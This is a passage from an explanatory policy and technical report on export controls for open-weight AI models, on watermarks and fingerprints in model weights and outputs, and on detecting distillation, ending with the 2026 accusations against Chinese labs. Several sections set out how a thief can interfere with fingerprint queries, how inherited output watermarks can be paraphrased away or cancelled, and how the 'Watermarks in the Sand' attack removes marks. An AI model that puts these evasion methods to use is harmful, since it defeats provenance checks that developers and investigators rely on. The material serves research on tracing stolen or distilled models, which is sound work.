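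Others doubt that the lead will last. Just Security accepts that export controls may buy time, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI now that developers around the world share and adapt open models. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the gap narrowed during three years of chip controls, and suggest that the controls pushed China to build cheap, open models. The narrowing does not prove this, because nobody knows how fast China would have advanced with unlimited chips.

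The case for an export control is therefore strongest where a short delay would give defenders time to prepare. It is weaker where a rival doesn't need the capability soon, since an army planning for a war in ten years can wait eight months for a better model.

### Military use of open models

Armies can also use models far behind the frontier. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early 13-billion-weight Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool designed to gather and process intelligence and answer military questions. Meta said its licence prohibited this use, but it had no practical way to stop people who already had the file. A watermark in the weights would have added little, because the researchers named Llama in their own paper.

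The researchers reportedly trained ChatBIT on only 100,000 military dialogue records, and their paper did not show that the army had deployed it. The training-compute threshold in the 2025 rule would have missed its base model. Meta trained its early 13-billion-weight models on no more than about 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, less than 1/600 of that threshold. At two bytes per weight, the weights of such a model take up only 26 gigabytes.

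*Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that the debate about dangerous models has concentrated on hypothetical help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and has neglected existing military uses of AI for intelligence, surveillance, target selection and reconnaissance. Commercial models can help with these tasks partly because their training data contains personal information, which an adversary could use to find or track people. Controls on compute and on the release of weights do not address this problem. The paper concludes that it may be necessary to keep personal data out of commercial models and to keep military systems separate from them.

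This is a strong objection to treating frontier weights as the only thing worth controlling. Controlling them could still be useful, since a better model could make surveillance cheaper or more accurate. But much of the capability that worries these authors is already in models anyone can download, which an export licence can no longer affect. Developers could keep personal data out of the next model only during training.

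### Current policy in Washington and Beijing

The American government has so far chosen not to restrict open weights. In July 2024 the NTIA concluded that the government should not limit their availability "at this time" but should keep watching for unacceptable risks, according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency considered marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to those of AI in general. Because strong Chinese models have already made the capability public, any one American release adds less risk, and a decision in Washington to stop publication would protect fewer people.

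The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan went further and encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed* describes a resulting tension between spreading open American models to gain influence and locking down the most advanced closed ones.

The voluntary scheme for showing frontier models to the government before release apparently leaves out open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that it should include them. A common objection is that testing them is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards in minutes. The article replies that people can also remove closed models' safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation. Testers could also examine an open model with its safeguards removed, to get a better idea of what a hostile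 user would have.

American officials have taken a harder line on Chinese models. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), the government seemed certain in July 2026 to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation. Neither step would remove a company's published models from the computers of people who had already downloaded them.

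China could do more than the United States to limit the supply of these models. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discusses reports from July that the Chinese commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about tighter export controls, possibly including limits on sending weights abroad. Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI at about the same time. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads a later proposal for new Chinese export controls as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. If Beijing did cut it off, an American control on new models would have more effect because foreign users would have fewer substitutes, but anyone who had already downloaded GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 would still have them.

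## What a mark in the weights can prove

An investigator who finds an unaltered copy of a stolen model can identify it without a watermark by comparing the file with the original, because two separate training runs will not produce the same trillion numbers. Watermarks and fingerprints are useful when someone has fine-tuned or compressed the copy, or when the investigator can send the model questions but cannot get the file.

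### Writing bits into the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, described what they believed was the first watermark for such a network. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it does its task. They added a second term to the loss:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w)

Here w stands for the weights that will carry the mark, E₀ is the ordinary loss, and E_R is a penalty that falls as the mark becomes easier to read. The constant λ, 0.01 in the paper, sets how much the mark counts relative to the task.

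The mark is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each of the chosen weights by a secret number, adds up the results and looks at the sign:

bit j = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

The secret numbers X are the key. Suppose the weights are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, and the key for one bit is 0.5, 1 and −2. The sum is 0.15 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.25, so the bit reads 0. If the owner wants a 1, the penalty pushes the sum upwards:

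E_R = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)]

In this formula, bⱼ is the bit the owner wants, and yⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the sum s into a number between 0 and 1. The penalty for the example is 0.83. Training might move the weights to 0.4, −0.1 and −0.1. The sum is then 0.3, so the bit now reads as 1, and the penalty falls to 0.55.

Uchida and colleagues put a 256-bit mark into an image classifier while training it. The marked network misclassified 7.97% of test images, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one. A large network has many sets of weights that do its task about equally well, so training can find one that also contains the mark. When they wrote the mark into a finished network instead, the error rate had risen to 10.57% by the time every bit was readable.

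To check for such a mark, an examiner needs the suspect's weights, the key and the location of the marked layer. Sending the model questions doesn't help, because the mark leaves its answers essentially unchanged.

### Secret prompts with set replies

A developer can instead train the model to give a fixed reply to a prompt that nobody else would type. For example, the model might always answer "Seventeen herons" when asked who repaired the violet lighthouse at Oslo station. An examiner with a list of such pairs can test a suspect model through an ordinary chat service without seeing the weights.

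A few pairs are enough to rule out luck. Suppose, for illustration, that an unrelated model would give each set reply one time in 1,000. If the replies are independent, its chance of giving at least five of ten set replies is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³.

The examiner also has to decide what counts as the right reply. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) explains that the strictest rule requires the model's output to begin with the exact reply, while looser rules accept the reply anywhere in the output or require only a keyword. Looser rules make the test harder to evade but increase the risk of a false match.

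A thief can interfere with tests that question a suspect model through its service because, as *iSeal* (2025) points out, the thief controls both the weights and the process that produces the answers. Nasery and colleagues acted as a hostile operator against ten schemes for identifying a model by its answers. Every test prompt failed in eight of the schemes, 94% failed in the ninth and 65% in the tenth, with little loss of quality for ordinary users. An examiner who has the weights can prevent this interference by running the model on a trusted computer.

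### Comparing natural features

A developer may be able to recognise its model without having planted a mark in it. *SELF* (2025) compares models by the singular values and eigenvalues of their weights, numbers that describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. These numbers stay the same under some rearrangements of the weights that would defeat a direct comparison. The comparison requires the weights of both models.

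Other methods look for quirks in a model's answers. Some train a classifier to tell models apart by their style, but Nasery and colleagues note that such a classifier can only choose among the models on a fixed list.

Natural features helped settle a dispute in 2024. The team behind Llama3-V had built it on another open model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without giving credit. People compared the two models' answers, and according to Xu and colleagues, the team acknowledged the violation and withdrew its model. Both models were public, so anyone could test them for as long as they liked.

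These methods also work on a model that was stolen before the developer marked it. But two models can resemble each other even if neither developer copied the other, because both descend from the same open-weight model. The examiner therefore has to compare the suspect model with known relatives as well as unrelated models.

| Method | What the examiner needs | Works through a chat service? | Can it distinguish recipients? |
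|---|---|---|---|
| Bits in the weights | The suspect's weights and the key | No | Yes, if each copy has different bits |
| Secret prompts | The list of prompts and replies | Yes, if the operator doesn't interfere | Yes, if each copy has different prompts |
| Natural features | Usually the weights of both models | Sometimes | No |

### How often an unrelated model would match

If an examiner applies a random key to an unrelated model, each bit should match the mark about half the time, like a coin toss. A 128-bit mark will then match 64 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(128 × ½ × ½), or about 5.7. A result of 100 matches is more than six standard deviations above the average. Its exact probability is the number of ways to get 100 or more matches, divided by the number of possible outcomes:

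P(100 or more) = [C(128, 100) + C(128, 101) + … + C(128, 128)] ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹

That is about one in 18 billion. But a developer looking for stolen copies may test thousands of models, and each test is another chance of a false match. For m unrelated models, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − P)ᵐ, which is close to m × P when P is very small.

| Matches required | Chance for one unrelated model | Chance of at least one false match in 10,000 |
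|---|---|---|
| 80 of 128 | 0.3% | Practically certain |
| 90 of 128 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4% |
| 100 of 128 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The owner has to fix the threshold before the search. With a threshold of 100 matching bits, the chance of accusing an innocent developer in a search of 10,000 models is about one in 1.8 million. If the best suspect matched 92 bits and the owner then lowered the threshold to 90, the result would look just as impressive but be much weaker evidence.

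The coin-toss assumption may also be wrong. Models trained on similar data with similar methods could have weights that lean the same way. If unrelated models matched 60% of the bits on average, the chance of 100 or more matches would rise to about one in 93,000, and a search of 10,000 models would have a 10% chance of a false match.

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *RandMark*, estimate the match rate instead of assuming it. They hide a 32-bit message in the way an image model represents a secret set of pictures, and accept up to five wrong bits per picture. They use 1,000 unrelated models and 1,000 altered copies of the marked one to estimate how often each kind will match. An examiner could do the same for language models, although there are far fewer independently trained frontier models to compare.

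### What survives fine-tuning and compression

A thief has reasons to alter a stolen model even if he knows nothing about watermarks. He may quantise the weights to get them out of the developer's network faster, prune them (set some of them to zero) to save memory, fine-tune the model for his own purposes, or merge it with another model. All of these change the numbers that carry the mark.

Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, protect their mark with a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that changes unpredictably if the input changes at all. They hash the secret key and use the resulting string both as the mark and to select which weights carry it. Someone who adds a second mark will then mostly alter different weights. In one test they made the second mark 1,000 times as strong as the first, and every bit of the first survived. When they did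 the same to a mark made by Uchida's method, only 54% of its bits were still correct, little better than chance.

People can also reorder or rescale a network's weights without changing what it does. In *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tie their mark to combinations of weights that these changes don't affect. They adjust 50 rows of the table that turns tokens into numbers, so that certain equations come out close to zero when the examiner uses the right key. The examiner also tries random keys, and a row counts as a match if the right key's result is among the best 20%.

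A wrong key will match about 10 of the 50 rows by luck, so Guo and colleagues require at least 30 matches. A wrong key has about a 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of reaching 30. If an examiner tests 100,000 users' keys, the chance that at least one wrong key does so is about 0.007%. After fine-tuning on as many as 100,000 examples, most rows still matched the correct key. If each row has an 80% chance of matching, the examiner will find the mark 99.96% of the time. That calculation assumes that the rows match independently, so it is less reliable than a count of successful tests.

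Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, mark models that send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. A secret phrase makes the model choose particular experts, and the choice represents a code. An examiner with the weights can observe the choice or look for the altered weights that cause it. An examiner without the weights can infer the code from the model's answers. Using 128 questions per copy, Liu and colleagues recovered 234 of 240 complete codes from text alone, but they tested only unaltered copies in this experiment.

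| Scheme | Models tested | After fine-tuning | After quantisation to 4 bits | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | Small image classifier | All 256 bits intact | – | Intact with 65% of the layer removed, 2 bits wrong with 80% |
| Yao and colleagues | Image classifiers | All bits intact | – | Nearly all bits intact |
| Guo and colleagues | Language models with 2 to 8 billion weights | 99.96% detection (calculated) | 100% detection, except 84% for one model | Nearly 100% detection with 10% removed |
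| Liu and colleagues | Language models with 7 to 31 billion weights | At least 98% of the code readable | All readable from the altered weights | All readable from the altered weights with half the experts removed |

Liu and colleagues could read the code more reliably from the weights than from which experts the model chose. After they removed a quarter of the experts in the marked layers, they could still read all of the code from the weights, but only 69% to 77% of it from the choice of experts.

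A mark's position can determine whether it is still detectable after fine-tuning. Chistyakova and Pautov (2025), in *ActiveMark*, placed a 32-bit mark at different depths in the image model CLIP and then fine-tuned the model for another task. They detected the mark in 98% of the test images when it was in the twelfth block of layers, but in none when it was in the eleventh.

Compression to four bits gave mixed results in other work. In *LineageMark* (2026), four users' marks in a language model with 1.3 billion weights each remained more than 90% readable. *VertMark* (2026) reports much weaker verification in several settings, although the text-generating models also became far less useful. Planted prompts in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) still worked after quantisation and, for most models, after fine-tuning. In *Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization* (2023), Li, Jiang and colleagues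 deliberately made a mark that appeared at full precision and vanished at eight bits.

The high percentages in the table are weaker evidence that a mark would survive a determined thief than they seem, because Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for only 300 steps, with two examples in each. *OpenStamp* (2026) tested a related kind of mark, which an examiner reads in the model's text. It reports that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on about 60 million tokens made every mark it compared harder to detect. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports that merging can also weaken earlier marks of that kind.

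Yao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both assume that the thief has little computing power, since someone with plenty could train their own model. That assumption makes sense for a company that wants to save money. But a state under chip controls might have too few chips to train a frontier model and still have enough to alter a stolen one heavily. With 10²⁴ operations, 1% of the threshold in the 2025 weights rule, the state could train a stolen model that uses 50 billion weights per token on another 3.3 trillion tokens. That is more than 50,000 times as many tokens as in the *OpenStamp* test.

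The inventors of a watermark also usually test it themselves. Liu and colleagues re-ran three rival schemes on their five models and could read, on average, 100%, 83.1% and 18.5% of the marks. They were comparing these schemes with their own, and the lowest-scoring one was designed for tracing text. An outside laboratory might rank the schemes differently.

Marking can also make a model less accurate. The models that Liu and colleagues marked kept 96.9% of their original accuracy on average, but one model's score on a mathematics test fell from 67.4% to 62.7%. A developer that has spent heavily to gain a small lead over its rivals may not want to give up part of that lead.

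### Rival claims to the same model

A match proves little if the person who reports it could have made up the key afterwards. In Uchida's scheme the key can be any set of numbers, so a rival who has the model can choose a mark and then calculate a key that extracts it from the unchanged weights. Yao and colleagues forged marks this way and matched 100% of the bits. In their own scheme the mark has to be the hash of the key, and their forgeries matched only about 49% of the bits, roughly what chance would produce.

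Hashing does not stop a rival from trying one key after another. If 100 of 128 bits must match, about one random key in 18 billion would pass, and a rival with enough time and computers could try that many. Yao and colleagues use 256 bits and require 88.28% of them, or 226, to match. They put the chance of a random match below 2⁻¹²⁸. The correct figure is about 2⁻¹²⁶, but trial and error is infeasible at either probability.

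The developer should also be able to prove when it chose the key. Before releasing a model or storing it abroad, it can hash the key, the mark, the test procedure and the threshold together, and file the hash with a notary who records the date. The hash does not reveal the key. If the developer later has to produce the key, anyone can hash the same material again and check the result against the notary's record. A rival who claims the model after a leak will have no such record dated before the leak, and the developer cannot quietly lower the threshold to get a match.

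A rival might add its own mark to a stolen model and lodge a record of it too. Guo et al. and Yao et al. settle such disputes by asking each side for a version that contains only its own mark. The owner can supply one, but the rival's versions all derive from the owner's marked copy, so they contain the owner's mark unless the rival has managed to remove it.

A neutral examiner should carry out the test, because if the developer did it alone, others would have to take its word for the result. The developer could publish the key so that everyone could check, but then the next thief would know which weights to alter. An examiner can keep the key confidential and test the suspect model among several unrelated ones without knowing which is which. A careful developer would plant more than one mark, so that it still had a secret one after using the first in a dispute.

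### Whose copy it was

When LLaMA appeared on BitTorrent in 2023, a mark that was the same in every copy would have confirmed only that the file was LLaMA, which nobody seriously doubted. To find out which of its vetted users had posted it, Meta would have needed to give each of them a slightly different copy.

In 2017, Uchida and colleagues proposed marking each recipient's copy by fine-tuning it separately, which takes a lot of computation if the model is large and has many users. Liu and colleagues avoid the repeated training. Their usual code has 16 positions with four possible values each, and they train one small set of weight changes for every value at every position, 64 in all. To make a copy for a new recipient, they add the 16 sets that match that recipient's code. This allows 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, different codes.

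For two of the researchers' smaller models, the initial training took 1.3 and 2.1 hours on a single chip, and each new copy took between 0.6 and 3.2 seconds to make. The researchers issued 10,000 different copies and traced every one to the right recipient.

Adding recipients increases the risk of a false accusation, so a threshold that is very safe for one mark may be too low for a long list of customers. Suppose a developer gives 10,000 recipients a different 128-bit mark each and checks 10,000 suspect models against all of them. Even if the developer requires at least 100 of the 128 bits to match, the chance of at least one false match across the 100 million comparisons is about 0.55%.

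Recipients may also compare their copies and combine them to blur the marks. Liu and colleagues counter this with codes that leave traces of several contributors in the combined model. The table gives the largest group in which they identified every member in every trial.

| Code | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 values | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 16 positions, 4 values | 20 | 8 | 5 |
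| 12 positions, 16 values | 64 | 50 | 20 |

Guo and colleagues could detect up to eight cooperating users in one configuration of Llama3-8B. That should be enough for a closed-weight developer that sends its weights to a dozen approved data centres. A company with 10,000 customers would face a greater risk, since one person could buy several copies under different names.

The schemes protect only the copies that carry a mark. Liu and colleagues assume that only the owner ever has the original model, from which the owner makes all the others. But a thief who breaks into the developer's network may take that original, so the developer would also have to mark its internal copies, with a different mark for each data centre and backup. If 100 engineers can read the same copy, the mark still won't show which of them took it.

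Even a correct match only narrows the search for the source of a leak. If the mark belongs to a cloud provider in Frankfurt, the leak may have come from one of the provider's employees, from an intruder in its network, or from someone at the developer who had a duplicate of the provider's copy. Investigators need access logs or seized computers to determine which. The mark also does not record when the file crossed a border or whether anyone had a licence to send it, so investigators need other evidence of both.

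### A stolen model that nobody can test

Liu and colleagues expect a model's owner to send queries to a suspect's public service, or to get the suspect's weights through a court order or on the grey market. These methods could work against a company that sells access to a stolen model, or against someone who posts it on Hugging Face, where a developer can download thousands of models and check them automatically.

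A foreign military or intelligence service can run the weights only for its own staff, on its own computers, disconnected from the internet. Outsiders then cannot send the model a secret prompt, and an American court has no practical way to make the service hand over the weights.

A better watermark would make very little difference here. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators have a 5% chance of obtaining the weights from such a service and a 95% chance of reading the mark if they do. They would identify the stolen model 4.75% of the time. A perfect watermark would raise that to 5%, while doubling their chance of obtaining the weights would raise it to 9.5%.

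Investigators might still get access to the model by luck. A defector could bring out a drive with the weights on it, or a contractor could use the same model in a commercial product. Soldiers could capture a device that runs a smaller version of it. An intelligence agency might copy the weights from the service's network and confirm the theft in private, but it could be reluctant to publish the result because that would reveal it had been inside the network. Otherwise investigators may have only a few documents that the model wrote, from which they could learn little about its weights.

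## What can be proved when a model is copied through its outputs

Distillation lets a company copy much of what a model can do without taking its weights, by training its own model on the original model's answers. The new model contains none of the original weights, so a watermark in those weights does not pass to it, and an examiner who compared the two files would find two different models.

### Training on another model's answers

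To copy a model through its outputs, a company trains its own model, called the student, on answers from the original, called the teacher. It writes prompts in the subject it wants the student to learn, sends them to the teacher through ordinary accounts, and saves the answers, along with the step-by-step reasoning if the service shows it. It then throws out wrong and unfinished answers and fine-tunes the student to predict the rest, token by token.

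Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, trained one open-weight model on the outputs of another. They had a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights work through 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on the 2,400 answers that passed their checks. The Qwen model's score on a school mathematics test rose from 64.5% to 75.5%.

Developers can make a model harder to copy through its outputs by hiding its reasoning. But *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have extracted hidden reasoning from encrypted parts of the responses and rebuilt useful reasoning from the answers and short summaries.

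Export controls on weights do not cover copying a model through its outputs, because the weights of the model being copied never leave its server. A cap on outgoing traffic does not help either, because the outputs are much smaller than the weights and leave the server as answers that somebody has paid for. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleges that six companies took billions of tokens from American models. At 4 bytes each, five billion tokens come to 20 gigabytes, a fiftieth of the size of a 1-terabyte weights file.

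The repealed 2025 rule had a clause on distillation, but an official would have had to prove that distillation took place before applying it.

### A mark in the choice of words

The developer can prepare such proof by marking the model's answers. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the "green list" method. Before the model chooses each token, the software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to select a new green list, say a quarter of the vocabulary. It then adds a fixed amount to the scores of the tokens on the list, which makes the model more likely to choose them.

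Adding 2 to the logits of green tokens multiplies the odds of picking one by e², or about 7.4, so a combined 25% chance becomes 71%. When only one word fits, as in the answer to a sum, this changes very little.

A detector with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If a text has N tokens, G of them green, and the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, then:

z = (G − γN) ÷ √(Nγ(1 − γ))

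The z-score measures how many standard deviations the count is above what chance would produce. Suppose 80 of 200 tokens are green and γ is 0.25. Chance would produce about 50, so z = 30 ÷ √37.5, or about 4.9. About two in a million unmarked texts of that length would contain 80 or more green tokens.

Some commercial models use a subtler watermarking method. A model normally uses random numbers to choose between similarly likely words. Google's SynthID instead computes those numbers from a key and the preceding words, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Google has marked Gemini's text this way since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced a version of this method on 14 August for future Claude models, to comply with European Union law. The mark is sparser in computer code and factual passages,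 where the model has fewer such choices.

### How a student inherits the mark

A student that learns to imitate marked text may also learn to prefer the marked words. Gu and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write 640,000 marked samples and trained an unmarked copy of the model on them. They then calculated a p-value for the student's own text, the chance that unmarked text would score at least as well. When the green list depended on one preceding token, a typical 200-token passage had a p-value of 8 × 10⁻⁷. When it depended on two, the p-value was 0.1, which is too high to count as proof. There are far more pairs of tokens than single tokens, so the student sees each pair less often and learns its green list less well.

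All the training text in that experiment carried the mark, whereas a real company would probably mix text from many sources. The trace would then be fainter, but an examiner can make up for this by collecting more text. Suppose a student chooses green tokens 26% of the time instead of 25%:

| Tokens scored | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens found | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 52 | 0.3 |
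| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,600 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 260,000 | 23.1 |

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. They call marked text "radioactive" if it leaves a detectable trace in a model trained on it. They had one Llama model write 100,000 instructions with answers, then trained an older Llama model on mixtures with different shares of marked text. If the examiners had the older model's weights, they fed marked text through it and recorded which token it would have chosen next at each point. Without the weights, they had to ask it about 10,000 questions.

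| What the examiner can use | With the answers the suspect collected | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect's weights | 1% of training text marked: p below 10⁻³⁰ | 5% marked: p below 10⁻⁵ |
| Its chat service only | 1% marked: p below 10⁻¹⁰ | 10% marked: p below 10⁻⁵ |

A developer therefore has a good reason to keep copies of the answers it sends to suspicious accounts. With those copies, it can detect a much smaller share of its text in a rival's training data than it could without them.

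A test this sensitive can also produce false positives. The examiners' questions contained marked text, and an unmarked model that repeated phrases from them appeared to carry the mark. The average p-value for unmarked models was below 10⁻³⁰ when the test scored repeated phrases and 0.42 when it excluded them, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns of a similar error when the owner does not apply the mark token by token. In that case, a model that was not copied from the owner's but writes much like it will choose green tokens too often.

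### Newer tests and other kinds of mark

In the *TextSeal* experiment, Sander and colleagues also trained student models on marked reasoning, using three kinds of mark, including SynthID's. All three marks passed to the students, and the strongest result for the team's own mark had a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. But the examiners had the student's weights and the exact text it was trained on, which few investigators will have.

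Chang and colleagues worked on the harder case, in which the examiner can only ask the suspect questions. They calculate how the weights of a small reference model would have to change to make the suspect's answers more likely. They do the same for text that the teacher wrote with its real key, and for text it wrote with each of 999 decoy keys. After removing the changes that unmarked models also cause, they compare how closely each key matches the suspect:

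p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) ÷ 1,000

They trained 1,200 students, from 24 starting models, for each version of the mark. At a threshold that would wrongly flag one innocent model in 1,000, they detected 79% of the students when the mark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The 2024 test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

With 999 decoys, p cannot fall below 0.001. That may be enough to justify looking more closely at one suspect, but it is weak evidence after a wide search. A developer that tested 1,000 innocent models at that threshold would have a 63% chance of at least one false match. It could lower this minimum by adding decoys, but the teacher would have to generate more text for each one.

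The test also failed when marked text made up 10% or less of the training data, and it worked only in the subject the student had learned from the teacher. Students that had learned mathematics from it showed almost no trace of the mark when answering questions about code or chatting.

Other researchers put the mark in something besides word choice. In *Asking Back*, Mehrabi and Hosseinmardi (2026) marked how the teacher interacts with users. The behaviour passed to students with a relative fidelity of 89% in one family of models and 45% in another. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) covers a student that learns only from the teacher's scores for its answers, without seeing the teacher's text. A mark still appeared in the student's problem-solving strategy and in the form of its answers.

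### Removing the trace

In the 2023 study, Gu and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on ordinary text removed the learned mark. In 2024, Sander and colleagues found that a second round of training on human-written text only weakened it, raising the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to about 10⁻⁸. The studies differed in both their training and their tests. Gu's team looked for the mark in single passages, while Sander's team pooled many predictions from the student's weights, which may reveal a trace too faint to show up in one passage.

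The 2026 results fit this explanation. Chang and colleagues trained their student models further on unmarked reasoning. For the mark that depended on three tokens, detection through the chat service then fell from about 95% to 1%, the rate expected by chance at the threshold they used. An examiner with the weights and the original training text could still identify 95% of the students. The extra training also slightly improved the students' mathematics scores. Students given reinforcement learning instead remained detectable.

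Investigators have a much better chance of finding the mark when a company publishes its student model's weights than when it offers only a chat service.

A company that knows about the mark can try to remove it. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that thoroughly removed inherited marks. The first paraphrases the teacher's answers before training, in a way that targets particular marks. The second cancels the mark as the student writes its own answers, and preserves what the student has learned. Because the second method works only while the student is answering, someone who had the weights could probably still find the mark.

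### The impossibility result

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under two assumptions, nobody can make a strong output watermark. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the text much worse.

The proof assumes that the attacker can tell whether an altered answer is as good as the original. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can lead from one good answer to practically any other.

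To remove a watermark, the attacker changes a few words, keeps the change if the answer is still as good, and repeats. After enough rounds, the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers and no longer depends on the watermark key. A detector that has few false positives must classify most good answers as unmarked, so it will almost certainly classify this one as unmarked too. The attacker can do this without knowing the key or the kind of watermark the developer used.

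Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three watermarking schemes. For the green-list watermark, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4 rated the altered texts slightly worse than the originals, with an average score of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The first assumption may be harder to meet in distillation than in cheating on an essay. A company distils a teacher model because it is better than the company's own models, and those weaker models might not detect a small change that breaks a proof. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking an answer is usually no harder than writing it. Their claim is plausible for mathematics with a known result, but less so for long reasoning about an open question.

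A distiller would also have to remove the mark more thoroughly than a student disguising the origin of one essay. If 100 independent texts each kept a z-score of 1.6, an examiner who had them all could combine them into a z-score of 16. The experiment did not test whether so faint a mark would pass to a model trained on the texts.

The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which survive only specified changes, such as copying or light editing. These can catch a company that doesn't know about the mark or doesn't bother to remove it, and they make distillation more expensive for companies that do remove it. Anthropic announced its mark publicly, so a company that distils newer Claude models has had the chance to learn about it.

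### Logs, names and shared mistakes

A developer can also look for distillation while it is happening. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs in the agencies' advisory, including accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike. A business that runs automated agents overnight could show the first two signs without distilling anything.

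Even good logs record only what the teacher model sent and to which account. Chinese companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts and buy access through resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. The developer may therefore be sure that somebody is harvesting its model's answers but not know who is training on them.

Some people look for clues in the student's outputs, such as a claim to be Claude or ChatGPT, or an odd mistake that a rival model also makes. Anyone can gather this evidence, but it is weak. A company can delete every mention of a rival's name from the data before training, so only careless distillers leave that clue. Two models can also share a mistake because they both learned it from the same web page.

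All these clues are ambiguous because so much text on the web now comes from AI models. People post chatbot answers on forums and publish collections of them for others to train on. Sander and colleagues noted in 2024 that crowd workers paid to write training examples have used ChatGPT to do the job. A company's model could therefore pick up a rival's phrases, name or watermark even if the company never opened an account with that rival.

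A match shows that the student probably learned from the teacher's text, but not how the company got that text. More sensitive tests do not remove this ambiguity. A test that can detect marked text when it makes up only 5% of a training set is more likely to pick up text that came from the web than one that needs 75%.

The text may have passed through another model first. Asia Times reports that the American company Thinking Machines Lab used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its model Inkling. If Kimi K2.5 had inherited a mark from an American teacher, Inkling might have picked up a trace of it.

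A company could also imitate a rival's watermark to damage that rival. Gu and colleagues trained a model on watermarked answers from a safety-trained Llama 2 model. The original gave no harmful answers to a set of toxic questions, while the imitation answered 71% of them harmfully. The original's watermark was typically detectable in those answers, with a p-value of 0.002. They therefore advise against using a watermark to blame a specific model.

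A developer could reduce the ambiguity by using a separate key for accounts it suspects. If a student matched that key but not the ordinary one, its maker probably got the text from those accounts rather than the web. Anthropic says its mark carries no information about users or organisations, so it does not distinguish between accounts in this way. The method would fail if the distiller spread its requests over accounts that nobody suspected.

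### The accusations of 2026

American companies made the first accusations. In a memorandum of 12 February to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI said that DeepSeek had used distillation to free-ride on American models, according to Asia Times. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities, according to PetaPixel's *The US is Concerned Over 'IP Theft' by Chinese AI Labs* (2026). In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Shepard's Bloomberg report, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026).

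Kimi K3's strong results brought the government into the dispute in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built a sophisticated internal platform for distilling American models (Lawfare). He also said the government had information that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3 (DW, 2026).

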